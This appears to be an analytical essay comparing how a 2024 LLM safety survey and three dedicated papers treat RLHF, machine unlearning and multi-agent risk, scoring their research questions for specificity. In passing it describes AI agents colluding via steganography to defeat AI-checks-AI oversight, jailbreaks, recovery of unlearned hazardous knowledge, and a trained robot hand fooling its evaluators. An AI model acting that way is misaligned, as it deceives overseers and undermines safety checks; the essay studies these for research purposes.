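# How deeply field-wide AI safety surveys and dedicated open-problem papers treat the same subjects

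## The four documents and the three subjects they share

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Researchers in the field sometimes write open-problem papers, which list unsolved problems and give some account of why each one matters, what people have tried and where they got stuck. A graduate student can pick a topic from such a list, and a company or government can learn from it which safety methods not to rely on too heavily.

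A field-wide survey covers the open problems of AI safety as a whole, with a section or less for each subject. A dedicated paper lists the open problems of a single subject. Many subjects get both treatments, and the part of a survey that covers a dedicated paper's subject is that paper's matching passage.

Four documents published within twenty months of one another allow a comparison on three subjects. The RLHF paper, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, July 2023), examines the main method companies use to train chatbots to behave. The field-wide survey, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), broadly covers the safety of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind those chatbots. It appeared in *Transactions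 on Machine Learning Research* in September 2024. The unlearning paper, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, January 2025), examines how far a trained model can be made to forget. The multi-agent report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025), classifies the dangers that arise when AI systems interact.

### The subjects

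Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a language model that has already learned to produce text. Casper and colleagues break the method into three steps. First, people look at samples of the model's output, often two answers side by side, and say which is better. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements and express them as a score. Last, they adjust the original model, now called the policy, so that its outputs score highly. Formally, they look for the policy settings that maximise the average of r̂(x) + λ, where x is an output, r̂(x) is its score from the reward model, and λ is an extra term that typically penalises drifting too far from the starting model. Without this penalty, language models often learn to write nonsense that scores well.

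The policy is trained to maximise a score that imitates human judgement, and that judgement may be wrong. Casper and colleagues show how information can be lost at the start, because a side-by-side comparison records which answer won but not by how much. Suppose a judge always rates type A answers 1, but rates type B answers 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%, when the judge overlooks what is good about them. A wins most comparisons, so training will favour A, even though B averages 4 on the judge's own ratings.

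Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has or shows chosen knowledge or behaviour. In the definition that Barez and colleagues give, the developer supplies a forget corpus (often called a forget set) of examples of what to remove. The changed model must neither retain nor display anything those examples demonstrate, and it must do as well as before on unrelated tasks. One of the simplest methods is gradient ascent, which adjusts the model's internal numbers to increase its errors on the forget corpus, whereas ordinary training adjusts them to reduce errors on the training examples.

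Both halves of the definition are hard to meet at once because pieces of knowledge inside a model are entangled. Barez and colleagues also distinguish two uses of unlearning. Data removal takes out a specific record, such as a person's private details after a request under European privacy law, and they consider it the most viable use. Capability control tries to remove an ability, such as planning a cyberattack or making a dangerous chemical. A model that has lost one recipe may work it out again from the ordinary chemistry it was supposed to keep. Unlearned knowledge can also return after a little further training, which is called relearning.

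Multi-agent risk concerns AI agents, systems that act with some independence, when several of them share a market, network or road. An agent can pass every test alone and still cause harm alongside others, because the outcome depends on what the others do. In a small demonstration, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell cars to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. They then ran 40 simulations with both on the same road. The two blocked the ambulance in 31 of them, while copies without the special training did so in only 2. The experimenters trained the conflict in on purpose and describe the set-up as simple, so the results don't show how often real vehicles would fail like this. The mechanism is still clear enough, since each driver follows a sound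 convention that is incompatible with the other's.

Hammond and colleagues call that failure miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to line up their actions. In conflict, by contrast, the agents' goals differ in part, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for some and worse for none. Making each agent faithful to its owner does not prevent conflict, since the owners may want incompatible things. Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others or defeats intended competition, as when sellers in a market quietly stop undercutting each other. Anwar and colleagues also stress correlated failure, in which many systems fail in the same way because they share components or training. Training a large model costs so much that many products rely on the same few models, and a trick that gets past one model's safeguards will often get past another's.

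### Aims and readers

Casper and colleagues wrote their paper because little public work systematically described the flaws of RLHF, even though research and product teams already knew many of them. They want to establish common knowledge among industry practitioners and to offer open questions to researchers. They also address policymakers, and one part of the paper covers what companies should disclose to the public or to auditors. They sort the problems into tractable ones, which better practice could solve while still using RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would need a method other than RLHF. Of the 32 authors, Stephen Casper of MIT and Xander Davies of Harvard did most of the writing and organising.

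Anwar and colleagues hope above all to help junior researchers and people new to the area find a project. They try to assume no more than a first-year graduate student in machine learning would know, and the chapter on social and political questions assumes less. They identify 18 challenges: seven in the scientific understanding of LLMs, six in the methods for building and deploying them, and five in their place in society. Under these they pose more than 200 research questions, numbered up to 214, each roughly large enough to be the basis of a dissertation. They wrote partly to answer a worry among academics that only companies with vast computing budgets can still do research that matters. They think universities can contribute to safety research.

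The survey describes itself as an agenda and states that it does "not attempt a comprehensive survey of any area". The label "survey" fits its coverage better than its ambition on any single topic. But it also recommends itself to newcomers for its "in-depth discussion of each challenge" and claims to be the most comprehensive and detailed treatment of LLM safety problems up to that time. Its claim to breadth is easy to grant, and its claim to depth can be checked against papers on a single subject.

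Fazl Barez of Oxford and 18 co-authors define the purpose of their unlearning paper partly by contrast with earlier surveys, which gave broad overviews of techniques and applications, mostly with privacy in view. They ask whether unlearning can do as much for AI safety as some people in the field want it to, and they argue that it cannot be a complete solution. They hope to guide future research towards realistic uses of the method and to mark where other approaches are needed. They name no particular readership, but these aims suggest that they are writing for people who already work on unlearning or are thinking of relying on it.

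The multi-agent report is the least like the other documents. It is the first technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI, and it has 44 authors, led by Lewis Hammond. Hammond and colleagues aim to describe specific mechanisms by which things go wrong, which they say goes beyond listing open research problems. They still propose research directions for every risk, so the report can be compared with the survey, but they organize these directions by risk, using three kinds of failure and seven factors that can lead to them. They leave out anything that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Their recommendations are for researchers in several disciplines, and also for governments and other bodies that could fund the work or regulate the results.

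### Shared authors and shared timing

The four documents have overlapping authors, so they are not independent opinions. Of the 2024 survey's 42 authors, 15 also co-wrote at least one of the dedicated papers. Seven had worked on the RLHF paper (Casper, Usman Anwar, Javier Rando, Tomasz Korbak, Lauro Langosco, Peter Hase and David Krueger). Four later worked on the unlearning paper (Casper, Krueger, Philip Torr and Jose Hernandez-Orallo). Six worked on the multi-agent report (Hammond, Alan Chan, Jakob Foerster, Christian Schroeder de Witt, Sumeet Motwani and Atoosa Kasirzadeh), which shares no author with the other two dedicated papers.

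Some of these people made substantial contributions. Anwar helped plan and write the RLHF paper and later led the survey. Casper led the RLHF paper and is listed as a major contributor to the survey. Krueger advised on both papers and is the survey's last author. Hammond edited the whole multi-agent report and led its section on collusion, while Foerster led the section on miscoordination and Schroeder de Witt the one on security.

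Anwar and colleagues cite the multi-agent report as "forthcoming" and refer readers to its Section 3.6 for the point that groups of agents may develop abilities no member has. Section 3.6 of the published report does cover that subject. Hammond's team had begun its discussions in 2023, with people from what is now the UK AI Security Institute, so the two groups worked in parallel for some time.

This overlap in authorship makes agreement between the survey and a dedicated paper weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be. When the survey treats a subject briefly, the reason is unlikely to be ignorance, at least where the person who wrote the longer treatment also worked on the survey.

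The survey came out after the RLHF paper and before the other two. It could therefore treat RLHF briefly and refer readers to Casper and colleagues in a footnote. The later unlearning paper, by Barez and colleagues, could draw on experiments that had not yet appeared when the survey went to press. The 2025 documents may look deeper partly because they had a few more months of results to include in a fast-moving field.

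Depth here means how far a document takes its reader beyond the statement that a problem exists. Length is easy to count but a poor measure of this, so the documents are compared on four points. The first is whether a student could start work on a research question as written, or would first have to decide which model, method and measurement it is about. The second is the evidence that a survey and a dedicated paper each cite for the same claim. The third is the limits stated in each document, meaning what it left out or could not settle. The fourth, which comes from outside the documents, is citation context, the sentence in which a later paper cites one of them. It shows whether the later authors wanted a particular finding or only a reference to prove that a problem is well known.

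## How much room each subject gets and how it is divided

Anwar and colleagues wrote about 1,350 words on multi-agent risk, at least 950 on the problems of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and just over 200 on unlearning. The dedicated papers on these subjects run from about 5,000 to about 20,000 words. In the survey, multi-agent risk has its own section, unlearning has two paragraphs in a section on another subject, and RLHF has no section, with its problems discussed throughout the document.

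The counts cover only running text, not headings, tables, captions, footnotes, appendices, bracketed citations or the lists of research questions. All figures are rounded, and those for whole papers could be off by a tenth. The total for the multi-agent report is an estimate, based on 44 pages of body text at roughly the density of its chapter on collusion. The survey's RLHF figure is a minimum because it covers only Section 3.2.

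| Subject | Document | Words | Subdivisions | Numbered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Anwar and colleagues | 950 or more | none of its own | 4 |
| RLHF | Casper and colleagues | 8,000, of which 3,600 list the problems | 4 groups, 23 problems | 0 |
| Unlearning | Anwar and colleagues | 200 | 2 paragraphs of Section 3.2.4 | 2 |
| Unlearning | Barez and colleagues | 5,300, of which 1,900 list the problems | 7 problem areas | 0 |
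| Multi-agent risk | Anwar and colleagues | 1,350 | 5 parts of Section 2.6 | 9 |
| Multi-agent risk | Hammond and colleagues | about 20,000 | 10 risks, 33 instances | 0 (40 unnumbered research directions) |

None of the dedicated papers numbers its research questions. Whole-paper word counts also exaggerate the gap between dedicated papers and surveys, because much of a dedicated paper is not about open problems. Barez and colleagues use only about a third of their words to state problems, and most of the rest to describe existing methods, ways of testing them and possible uses. Casper and colleagues write nearly 2,000 words on techniques that could improve or accompany RLHF and about 800 on governance, including 11 items that companies should disclose. Counting only the lists of problems lowers the ratio from about eight to one to about four to one for RLHF, and from about 26 to one to about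 nine to one for unlearning.

### Multi-agent risk

Multi-agent safety is one of the survey's 18 challenges, at the same level as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and the study of what goes on inside models. Its section takes up four of roughly 100 pages and has nine of the 214 questions, so it is slightly shorter than the average challenge.

Anwar and colleagues divide the section into five parts. The first covers the habits a language model brings to interactions with other agents. Little of its training will have involved such interactions, so it will rely on habits learned from human text, which might include altruism but also spite. The second part covers correlated failure, and the third covers the possibility that a group of agents can do something no member can do alone. The fourth is about collusion, and the fifth is about whether decades of research on simpler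 learning agents will apply to language models.

Hammond and colleagues divide the subject into three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors. The risk factors are information asymmetries (some agents know things that others do not), network effects (faults can spread from agent to agent), selection pressures (competition or human data can favour bad traits), destabilising dynamics (agents that keep adapting to one another can become unstable), commitment and trust, goals and abilities that emerge only in a group, and security. Each of the ten gets a chapter of three or four pages with a definition, a list of instances and a list of research directions, so one risk factor gets about as many pages as the survey spends on the whole subject.

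The extra room is unevenly spread. The survey by Anwar and colleagues has about 250 words on collusion, while the paper by Hammond and colleagues has about 1,250, plus 300 in two case studies. Most of the survey's passage concerns steganography (hiding a message inside innocent-looking text), and price-fixing by simple algorithms gets one sentence. Hammond and colleagues start with why the ordinary idea of collusion fits AI badly. It may be hard to say that a trading program intends anything, and existing law may not cover what it does. Lawyers also distinguish explicit agreements to collude from tacit collusion, and that line may blur when agents communicate in ways unlike ours. Hammond and colleagues also point out, as the survey's passage does not, that several proposed safety methods rely on one AI system checking or attacking another and stop working if the two cooperate.

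The survey has about 170 words on correlated failure. The multi-agent report has about 240 in its chapter on network effects and returns to the subject in a later chapter on safety. Both passages rest on the point that products share a few models. The survey is arguably more concrete on remedies. Anwar and colleagues ask whether prompting each agent with a different personality or set of ethical principles would be enough, or whether agents need training that rewards variety. Hammond and colleagues recommend diversifying the models, watching for correlated behaviour and rolling out updates gradually. A reader interested only in this problem would lose little by reading the survey alone.

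The survey has no separate part on five of the ten risks: miscoordination, information asymmetries, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust, and security. It mentions some of them briefly. For example, the opening paragraph mentions market failures caused by asymmetric information, and a later list of abilities worth measuring includes making and keeping credible commitments.

The survey's phrase about commitments makes credible commitment sound like a useful skill and leaves out the danger. As Hammond and colleagues explain, an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. Ransomware works better if the attacker can guarantee that victims will get their data back after payment. A commitment is more believable if no human can cancel it, so people who want to be believed have an incentive to take humans out of the decision. Two parties may also race to commit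 first and end up bound to incompatible positions.

Destabilising dynamics lose the most detail in the survey, which gives them one sentence on feedback loops that produce new behaviour. Hammond and colleagues treat agents that learn from one another as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time according to fixed rules, and examine what such systems can do other than settle. In one of their examples, a single agent using Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of each action from experience, will reach the best strategy under modest conditions, but several agents using it at once with partly different goals can cycle without ever settling. Work on simple learning agents has also found chaotic behaviour, where tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes, and this can become the norm as the number of agents grows. Hammond and colleagues know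 of no case of this in frontier systems.

One subject is more prominent in the survey. The longest of Anwar and colleagues' five parts, at about 270 words, covers whether results from multi-agent reinforcement learning apply to language models. Researchers in that field train agents by trial and error in shared environments, and have found several ways to get selfish agents to cooperate, such as letting them pay each other or build reputations. Anwar and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that these results apply. Language models have no explicit objective to adjust, they share many human biases and so do not behave like consistent maximisers, and they are too large for methods that need enormous numbers of trials. Hammond and colleagues agree that these techniques have not yet been applied to language-model agents, but they mention this only in a remark under conflict and do not treat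 it as a separate problem.

### Unlearning

The unlearning passage is in Section 3.2.4, on targeted changes to a model's behaviour. The first paragraph covers neighbouring techniques such as model editing, which alters the few components thought to store a particular fact. The other two cover unlearning. Anwar and colleagues write that methods based on further training can make a model forget a domain but can fail to erase it fully, and that existing studies mostly remove facts rather than abilities. They add that researchers still need to find out whether unlearning is a competitive option for safety.

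The survey's last sentence on unlearning lists five requirements. An unlearning method should work in new circumstances, beat simple alternatives, leave unrelated abilities intact, withstand attempts to bring the knowledge back, and withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. Barez and colleagues also propose five dimensions for judging a method, and four are close to the survey's: whether forgetting carries over to other wordings, whether harmless abilities survive, whether the method resists attack, and whether it resists relearning. Their fifth is computing cost, while the survey's remaining requirement is beating simple alternatives.

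A simple alternative to more elaborate unlearning techniques is to instruct the model not to use certain knowledge. Barez and colleagues list this among seven families of unlearning methods and discuss the resources needed to run it. Anwar and colleagues treat it as a baseline that more elaborate techniques struggle to beat, and note that it is not secure, because users can extract the hidden instructions. A student could take a sharper test from the 200 words by Anwar and colleagues than from the 5,300 by Barez and colleagues, because the shorter treatment implies that a new method has achieved little if it does no better than an instruction.

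The dedicated paper adds the problems that arise once someone tries to use unlearning as a safety measure. Barez and colleagues sort these into seven areas:

- **Evaluation (4.1).** Passing a test for specific content does not show that the model has lost the underlying ability, and nobody knows how to test for gradual recovery over long use.
- **Relearning (4.2).** The further training that restores the knowledge can use harmless, unrelated data.
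- **Harmful abilities from harmless parts (4.3).** A dangerous ability can arise from combinations of knowledge that the model has good reason to keep.
- **Context (4.4).** The same detail about a software flaw helps a defender and an attacker, so whether to remove it depends on who is asking.
- **Levels of intervention (4.5).** Researchers can change individual weights or target whole concepts, but they don't fully understand how the two relate.
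- **Repeated unlearning (4.6).** Each request starts from a model that earlier requests have already damaged, so the losses accumulate.
- **Interactions (4.7).** Unlearning can interfere with other safety measures, and combining several of them can compound the loss of performance.

The survey has almost nothing that corresponds to areas 4.4 to 4.7. One problem in the discussion of context is that a model that no longer understands security flaws may also fail to notice and avoid them in its own work, so removing dangerous knowledge can also remove part of what kept the model safe. The discussion of repeated requests covers whether to handle them one by one or in batches. Neither point can be inferred from the survey's two paragraphs.

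However, the seven areas overlap. The argument that a model can rebuild a lost ability from what it still knows appears under evaluation, makes up all of area 4.3, and comes up again under interactions. The areas also differ widely in length. Relearning, probably the problem with the most direct consequences for anyone who releases a model's weights, gets about 110 words in the dedicated paper. The survey gives it a single clause, but most of what the longer treatment adds is citations.

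The count of 200 words is based on a narrow definition of the subject. Anwar and colleagues spend another 310 words or so on why large language models resist forgetting, and about 220 on removing abilities that nobody knows a model has. With these and scattered mentions elsewhere, the total is about 750 words, and four of the eight questions in Section 3.2 belong to the subject. The wider passage also covers two topics missing from the seven areas. The first is why large language models mostly keep old skills when they learn new ones, although neural networks often lose them. Their size or architecture is a possible reason. The second is how to remove unknown abilities, since unlearning needs a forget corpus and nobody can collect examples of an ability they have not discovered. Anwar and colleagues suggest compressing a model, or training a smaller one to imitate it, in the hope that obscure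 abilities are lost in the process.

The survey's stray mentions of unlearning also raise the alternative of never teaching a model the dangerous material, which isn't among the dedicated paper's problem areas. In Section 2.7.2, on the trade-off between safety and performance, Anwar and colleagues name unlearning as one way to build a model that is expert in some fields and ignorant in others. They add that changes to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, "may prove more promising". In Section 3.1.5 they suggest pretraining models so that later unlearning becomes easier. The survey could easily raise the alternative because it already covered pretraining.

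### RLHF

The survey has no section on RLHF. The closest is Section 3.2, on fine-tuning, which is any further training of a model that has already learned to produce text. Anwar and colleagues discuss human feedback there together with feedback from other language models. Only one of the section's five parts, about 200 words long, covers reward models, and its theme is that training can carry over to new situations in unpredictable ways. None of the section's eight closing questions mentions a reward model.

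The survey covers much of the RLHF paper's subject matter elsewhere, under other names. Casper and colleagues worry that evaluators make mistakes, and the survey has a part on the fallibility of crowdsourced human evaluation (3.3.5). Their concern that people can't judge work beyond their own ability falls under the part on scalable oversight (3.3.7), the problem of supervising capable systems with limited human effort. Their point that a hostile evaluator could plant harmful examples belongs with the section on data poisoning (3.6). The survey gives the loss of variety after training a clause in its section on trade-offs (2.7) and mentions power-seeking among the risks of agents (2.5). It covers the difficulty of fitting a diverse society into one reward function in a part on managing conflicts between values, in the chapter on social questions (4.1.2).

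Casper and colleagues write that many of the problems they list are instances of broader ones in machine learning, and that others belong to the whole project of aligning AI with human values. The dispersal is therefore reasonable, since a survey organised by challenge will naturally file such problems under the broader heading. It also has an advantage, because fallible human judgement affects testing as well as training and can reasonably be discussed in a section on evaluation.

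The survey's arrangement loses the order of events in training. Casper and colleagues arrange their 23 problems by the training step at which each arises: ten with the human feedback, five with the reward model, six with the policy, and two with training the reward model and policy together. Nearly half of the words in the list concern the feedback. This arrangement shows an engineer which step to fix and how an error at one step escapes notice at another. Developers usually can't check a reward model against the true reward, because if they knew the true reward they wouldn't need the model. Instead, they train a policy with it and ask people whether they like the results. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so both tend to fail on the same cases. Readers of the survey would have to piece this together from Sections 3.2 and 3.3.

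The two problems of joint training show most clearly what the survey leaves out. Casper and colleagues describe them as rather unique to RLHF, but they appear neither in the survey's Section 3.2 nor among its 18 challenges. The first is a feedback loop. If developers collect new judgements on the policy's own outputs, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the data, while underrated features disappear. Once the policy stops producing alternatives, people have nothing better to choose, and the error becomes hard to correct. The second is timing. A reward model is least accurate on outputs unlike those it learned from, and training pushes the policy towards such unfamiliar outputs, so developers stop at intervals to gather fresh judgements. Stopping too often wastes information in the judgements they have, and stopping too rarely lets the policy produce outputs for which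 the reward model's scores mean little.

The survey also covers the choice of feedback in just one sentence, which suggests that researchers explore finer-grained feedback or written critiques. Casper and colleagues spend almost 500 words on five forms: comparisons, numerical scores, labels, corrections and comments in plain language. Scores carry more information than comparisons, for instance, but people find them harder to give and apply them inconsistently. Labels are quick, but if the right answer is not among the options, the model may draw the wrong lesson from whichever one the person picks.

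The survey covers adversarial training in more depth than the dedicated paper does. Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and then training it not to. Anwar and colleagues wrote about 430 words on its weaknesses and possible replacements, whereas the corresponding passages in the RLHF paper total fewer than 300 words and recommend the method in a single sentence. The survey explains that this training may fail because people find only a few bad examples by hand, and a model can satisfy those few by learning some superficial feature of them. It then discusses latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's internal states directly instead of searching for harmful prompts. This may expose failures that prompts rarely trigger, but it might also make the model weaker against the prompts that people can write.

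The RLHF paper's list also doesn't include the question of how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. According to several studies that Anwar and colleagues cite, fine-tuning may only add a thin wrapper around abilities learned in pretraining. One of them found that it mostly changes a small fraction of words, related to disclaimers and conversational style, and mostly near the start of a text. Other work found that fine-tuning sometimes adds abilities, so the question remains open. It applies to every kind of fine-tuning, which is presumably why a field-wide survey includes it and a paper on the steps of RLHF does not.

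### Whether timing explains the gap

Anwar and colleagues did not give RLHF its own section in the survey, and a footnote cites the earlier RLHF paper as a "complementary discussion". That paper appeared 14 months before the survey's journal version, and the two share seven authors. This suggests that the survey is not brief only because dedicated work came later. More likely, the existing list of open problems made a second one unnecessary.

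Multi-agent risk is also evidence against the timing explanation, since it has the longest passage of the three subjects even though its dedicated report was still unpublished. Anwar and colleagues cite the forthcoming report twice, once to point to its section on emergence and once in the opening paragraph, among works arguing that multi-agent safety will need deliberate effort. This referral accompanies a full section, whereas the one for RLHF partly replaces a full section.

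A subject's age is no better at explaining how much room it gets. Hammond and colleagues name a 2019 paper on multi-agent failures and a 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict, so the subject had specialist lists well before the survey. The standard form of RLHF dates from 2017, and Barez and colleagues trace unlearning to 2015.

In Hammond and colleagues' summary of earlier field-wide surveys, Dario Amodei and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) covers side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to changed conditions, while Dan Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 survey sorts its problems into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. RLHF, unlearning and multi-agent risk are not among these nine headings, though reward hacking and scalable oversight are now items inside the RLHF paper. Surveys of the whole field have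 tended to use headings for kinds of failure, so methods such as RLHF and unlearning have no natural place in them, however much people have written about them. Multi-agent risk, which is a kind of failure or a family of them, got a heading in 2024.

Timing is a more plausible explanation for the difference in coverage of unlearning than of the other subjects. Some of the work behind the dedicated paper's section on relearning dates from October 2024, a month after the survey's journal publication. But the survey's list of five requirements already included robustness to relearning, so the later results added evidence for a problem that Anwar and colleagues had named. The survey also omits the problem of repeated unlearning requests, and timing can't explain that, because two of the three works that Barez and colleagues cite for it date from 2022 and 2023.

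## How specific the research questions are

A paper can cover a subject at length without giving a student a question to start on. Anwar and colleagues end each section of their survey with a numbered list of questions. The dedicated papers have no such lists, so a reader has to look for research tasks in headings, remarks about future work and descriptions of what goes wrong. This section compares the survey with the dedicated papers using five checks, each about a choice that someone has to make before running an experiment.

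- **System.** Is it clear which model, group of agents or test environment to study? "An LLM" or "LLM agents" is not enough, because that covers nearly everything in the survey.
- **Intervention.** Is it clear what the researcher should do or vary, in terms precise enough to look up?
- **Measure.** Is it clear what to record, such as a test score or a particular behaviour?
- **Comparison.** Is it clear what to set the result against, such as a simpler method or an untreated model? The word "better" alone is not enough.
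- **Answer.** Is it clear what result would settle the question? A question that opens with "can we" passes only if it describes the finished product closely enough to test, because a failed attempt doesn't show that the thing is impossible.

The following invented question is specific enough to pass all five, but it covers only one experiment. A student takes two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model and removes knowledge of pathogens from one by gradient ascent and from the other by a newer method. The student then trains both on 100 harmless documents and asks which copy regains more of the knowledge on a multiple-choice test, having decided beforehand that a gap of ten points would count as a difference.

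Each item below gets one mark for each check it passes, with no half marks. It gets two scores, one for its wording alone and one for its wording plus the surrounding text. For the survey, that text is the discussion before the list of questions. For the RLHF paper, it is the paragraph under the heading and a short appendix entry, and for the other two papers it is the section or chapter. The second score is fairer because Anwar and colleagues put motivation and background before their questions. The first measures how much a reader gets from skimming.

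### Unlearning

In Question 82, the survey's main question on unlearning, Anwar and colleagues ask whether unlearning techniques can "be used or extended to precisely remove knowledge and capabilities from an LLM". The wording specifies only the intervention. It gives no measure for "precisely", and because a technique could always be extended further, no failure would settle the question as a no. The discussion in Section 3.2.4 adds five requirements, under which a researcher would record performance on unrelated tasks, try to recover the removed knowledge, and use a plain instruction as the baseline. A method that met all five would answer the question with a yes. Only the system remains unspecified, so the score rises from one to four.

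Question 83 is how to reliably benchmark methods for making targeted changes to a model's behaviour. The question alone gets no marks, because it is a request for a measure and "targeted changes" could mean almost anything. The discussion lists the methods to test, from model editing to unlearning, and the five requirements again provide things to measure and a baseline. Neither explains what would make a benchmark reliable, so the total is three.

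Question 65 comes from a different section, on the trade-off between safety and performance. Anwar and colleagues ask whether developers can build "savants", models that excel in some fields and know nothing about dangerous ones such as weapons. The question meets the measure criterion because a student could test a model in both kinds of field, and the answer criterion because a model with that profile would settle it. A stricter reader would say it fails both, because nobody has specified how little the model must know about the dangerous fields. The discussion adds possible interventions, either unlearning or a change to pretraining.

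Barez and colleagues give three things to examine when verifying that unlearning has worked, in their Section 4.1:

1. How a model might rebuild a lost ability indirectly, for example by combining basic programming concepts into a security exploit. The example supplies a measure, namely whether the model can produce the exploit.
2. How the remaining knowledge might combine into a harmful ability. This is nearly the same task without the example, so it gets nothing.
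3. Whether unlearning withstands deliberate attempts to recover the ability. This passes on intervention (the recovery attempt), comparison (before and after it) and answer (the ability returns or it doesn't).

The rest of Section 4.1 adds detail to all three items. Barez and colleagues contrast a test for specific content with a test for the underlying ability, which gives the first two items a comparison. They also say that forgotten knowledge should not reappear in long interactions or new contexts, a standard that gives the first two items an answer and the recovery item a measure. The items' totals are three, two and four.

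The call for benchmarks in Section 4.2 is a single sentence about "tamper-resistant unlearning", meaning unlearning that survives later changes to the model. That sentence specifies only the intervention, but the rest of its short paragraph supplies nearly all the other details. The models at risk are those with public weights or those that customers can fine-tune. The test is to fine-tune the model on a small amount of harmless, unrelated data and check whether the hazardous knowledge returns. The baseline is existing tamper-resistant methods, which fall short in efficiency, stability and performance on ordinary tasks. Counting the intervention, the paragraph specifies four details.

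Section 4.5 is much longer and much vaguer. Barez and colleagues write that progress requires advances in three areas, with three tasks in each, and none of the nine tasks passes more than one check. Two of them fix an intervention: changing particular circuits (groups of connected components inside a model) while limiting the effect on their neighbours, and using formal verification, which means mathematical proof that a system stays within set bounds. Three imply a comparison:

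- forecasting how a change will spread through the network, because a student can set the forecast against what happens;
- building "comprehensive testing frameworks" for subtle changes in both targeted and untargeted abilities, because a change has a before and an after;
- checking that altered circuits still work across different contexts and inputs.

The other four tasks, which pass none of the checks, are handling features that overlap inside the network, building tools that work at different scales, spotting interactions with seemingly unrelated abilities, and monitoring long-term effects. The nine tasks read more like the specification of a large engineering programme than research questions. A student who picked the testing frameworks would still have to choose the model, the abilities, the tests and the standard of success. The survey has the same fault in places. For example, question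 79 is a request for "comprehensive benchmarks" of another kind.

The most specific question in the unlearning paper is in the last sentence of Section 4.6, where Barez and colleagues ask whether developers should combine several removal requests before carrying them out. The question has a yes-or-no answer and specifies both an intervention and a comparison, which is handling requests one at a time. The section provides the measure, which is the performance a model loses with each round. The same sentence also asks a looser question about how to mix unlearning with ongoing learning, which specifies an intervention and uses the same measure.

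| Item | Passed on wording alone | Added by surrounding text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, question 65 | measure, answer | intervention | 3 |
| Survey, question 82 | intervention | measure, comparison, answer | 4 |
| Survey, question 83 | none | intervention, measure, comparison | 3 |
| Unlearning paper, rebuilding abilities indirectly | measure | comparison, answer | 3 |
| Unlearning paper, recombining what remains | none | comparison, answer | 2 |
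| Unlearning paper, deliberate recovery | intervention, comparison, answer | measure | 4 |
| Unlearning paper, tamper-resistance benchmarks | intervention | system, measure, comparison | 4 |
| Unlearning paper, nine tasks in Section 4.5 | one check for five tasks, none for four | none | 0 or 1 each |
| Unlearning paper, combining removal requests | intervention, comparison, answer | measure | 4 |
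| Unlearning paper, mixing with ongoing learning | intervention | measure | 2 |

How the unlearning paper and the survey compare depends on whether the nine tasks are counted. Without them, the unlearning paper averages 3.2 marks with its surrounding text and the survey averages 3.3. With them, the unlearning paper drops to 1.6. Four further directions in Section 4.7, such as ways to map the dependencies between pieces of knowledge before unlearning, are about as broad as the nine tasks and would not raise the average.

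### RLHF

Questions 77 to 81 are about fine-tuning in general, so the comparison with the RLHF paper is looser here. Judged by wording alone, Question 78 is the most specific of them. Anwar and colleagues ask why large language models resist forgetting, and how that resistance depends on the model's size, its architecture and the optimisation method used in training. A student knows what to vary and compare, and any clear relation between size and forgetting would be an answer. The wording leaves out how to measure forgetting, which is tricky because a skill that seems lost often comes back with the right prompt or a little training. The discussion explains this, which implies that a student should measure how easily the skill returns. It also notes that earlier explanations came from vision models or from smaller language models tuned for specific tasks. A generous reader might count that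 as specifying the system to study, since it shows which models are missing from the evidence.

In question 81, Anwar and colleagues ask how to make sure that fine-tuning on a few adversarial examples generalizes correctly, and whether latent adversarial training or process supervision (checking each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final output) would be viable. The question names specific interventions and is clear enough to answer, though a strict reader could object that "viable" is no clearer than "better". The discussion provides a comparison, ordinary adversarial training, which doesn't reliably protect a model against new attacks of the same kind. The success rate of such attacks is therefore the natural measure. The discussion also describes a possible drawback of latent adversarial training, so a student knows which side effect to look for.

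The other three questions are less specific. Question 77 concerns how far fine-tuning can change a model and how far pretraining determines the concepts the model uses. It specifies an intervention and, since a change has a before and an after, a comparison. The discussion adds a measure by suggesting tests on controlled sets of tasks. Question 79, on benchmarks for how fine-tuning generalises, and question 80, on fine-tuning methods that generalise better, each specify only the intervention. Their shared discussion gives examples of failure, such as safety training that doesn't carry over to text in base64 (which encodes data as letters and digits) or to languages with little training data. Those examples supply a measure, and the suggestion to compare fine-tuning methods on one benchmark supplies a comparison. Neither question specifies a result that would complete the work.

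Casper and colleagues wrote problems instead of questions, and each problem's heading is a claim, such as "Partial observability limits human evaluators". None of these headings passes any check on its own. That score is a little unfair, because the headings weren't meant as projects, and the paragraphs below them are more specific.

**Partial observability** means that evaluators cannot see everything that matters. The paragraph describes a robotic hand that learned to grasp an object from the judgements of people who saw only flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. This example specifies a system, a variable (what evaluators see) and a measure (whether the hand moves towards the object). The appendix suggests showing evaluators everything that the policy observes, which provides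 the comparison, but adds that presenting all this in a form people can easily understand may be hard. Only a criterion for success is missing, so a student could turn the paragraph into an experiment within an afternoon, for example to test how much of the extra information people need to stop being fooled.

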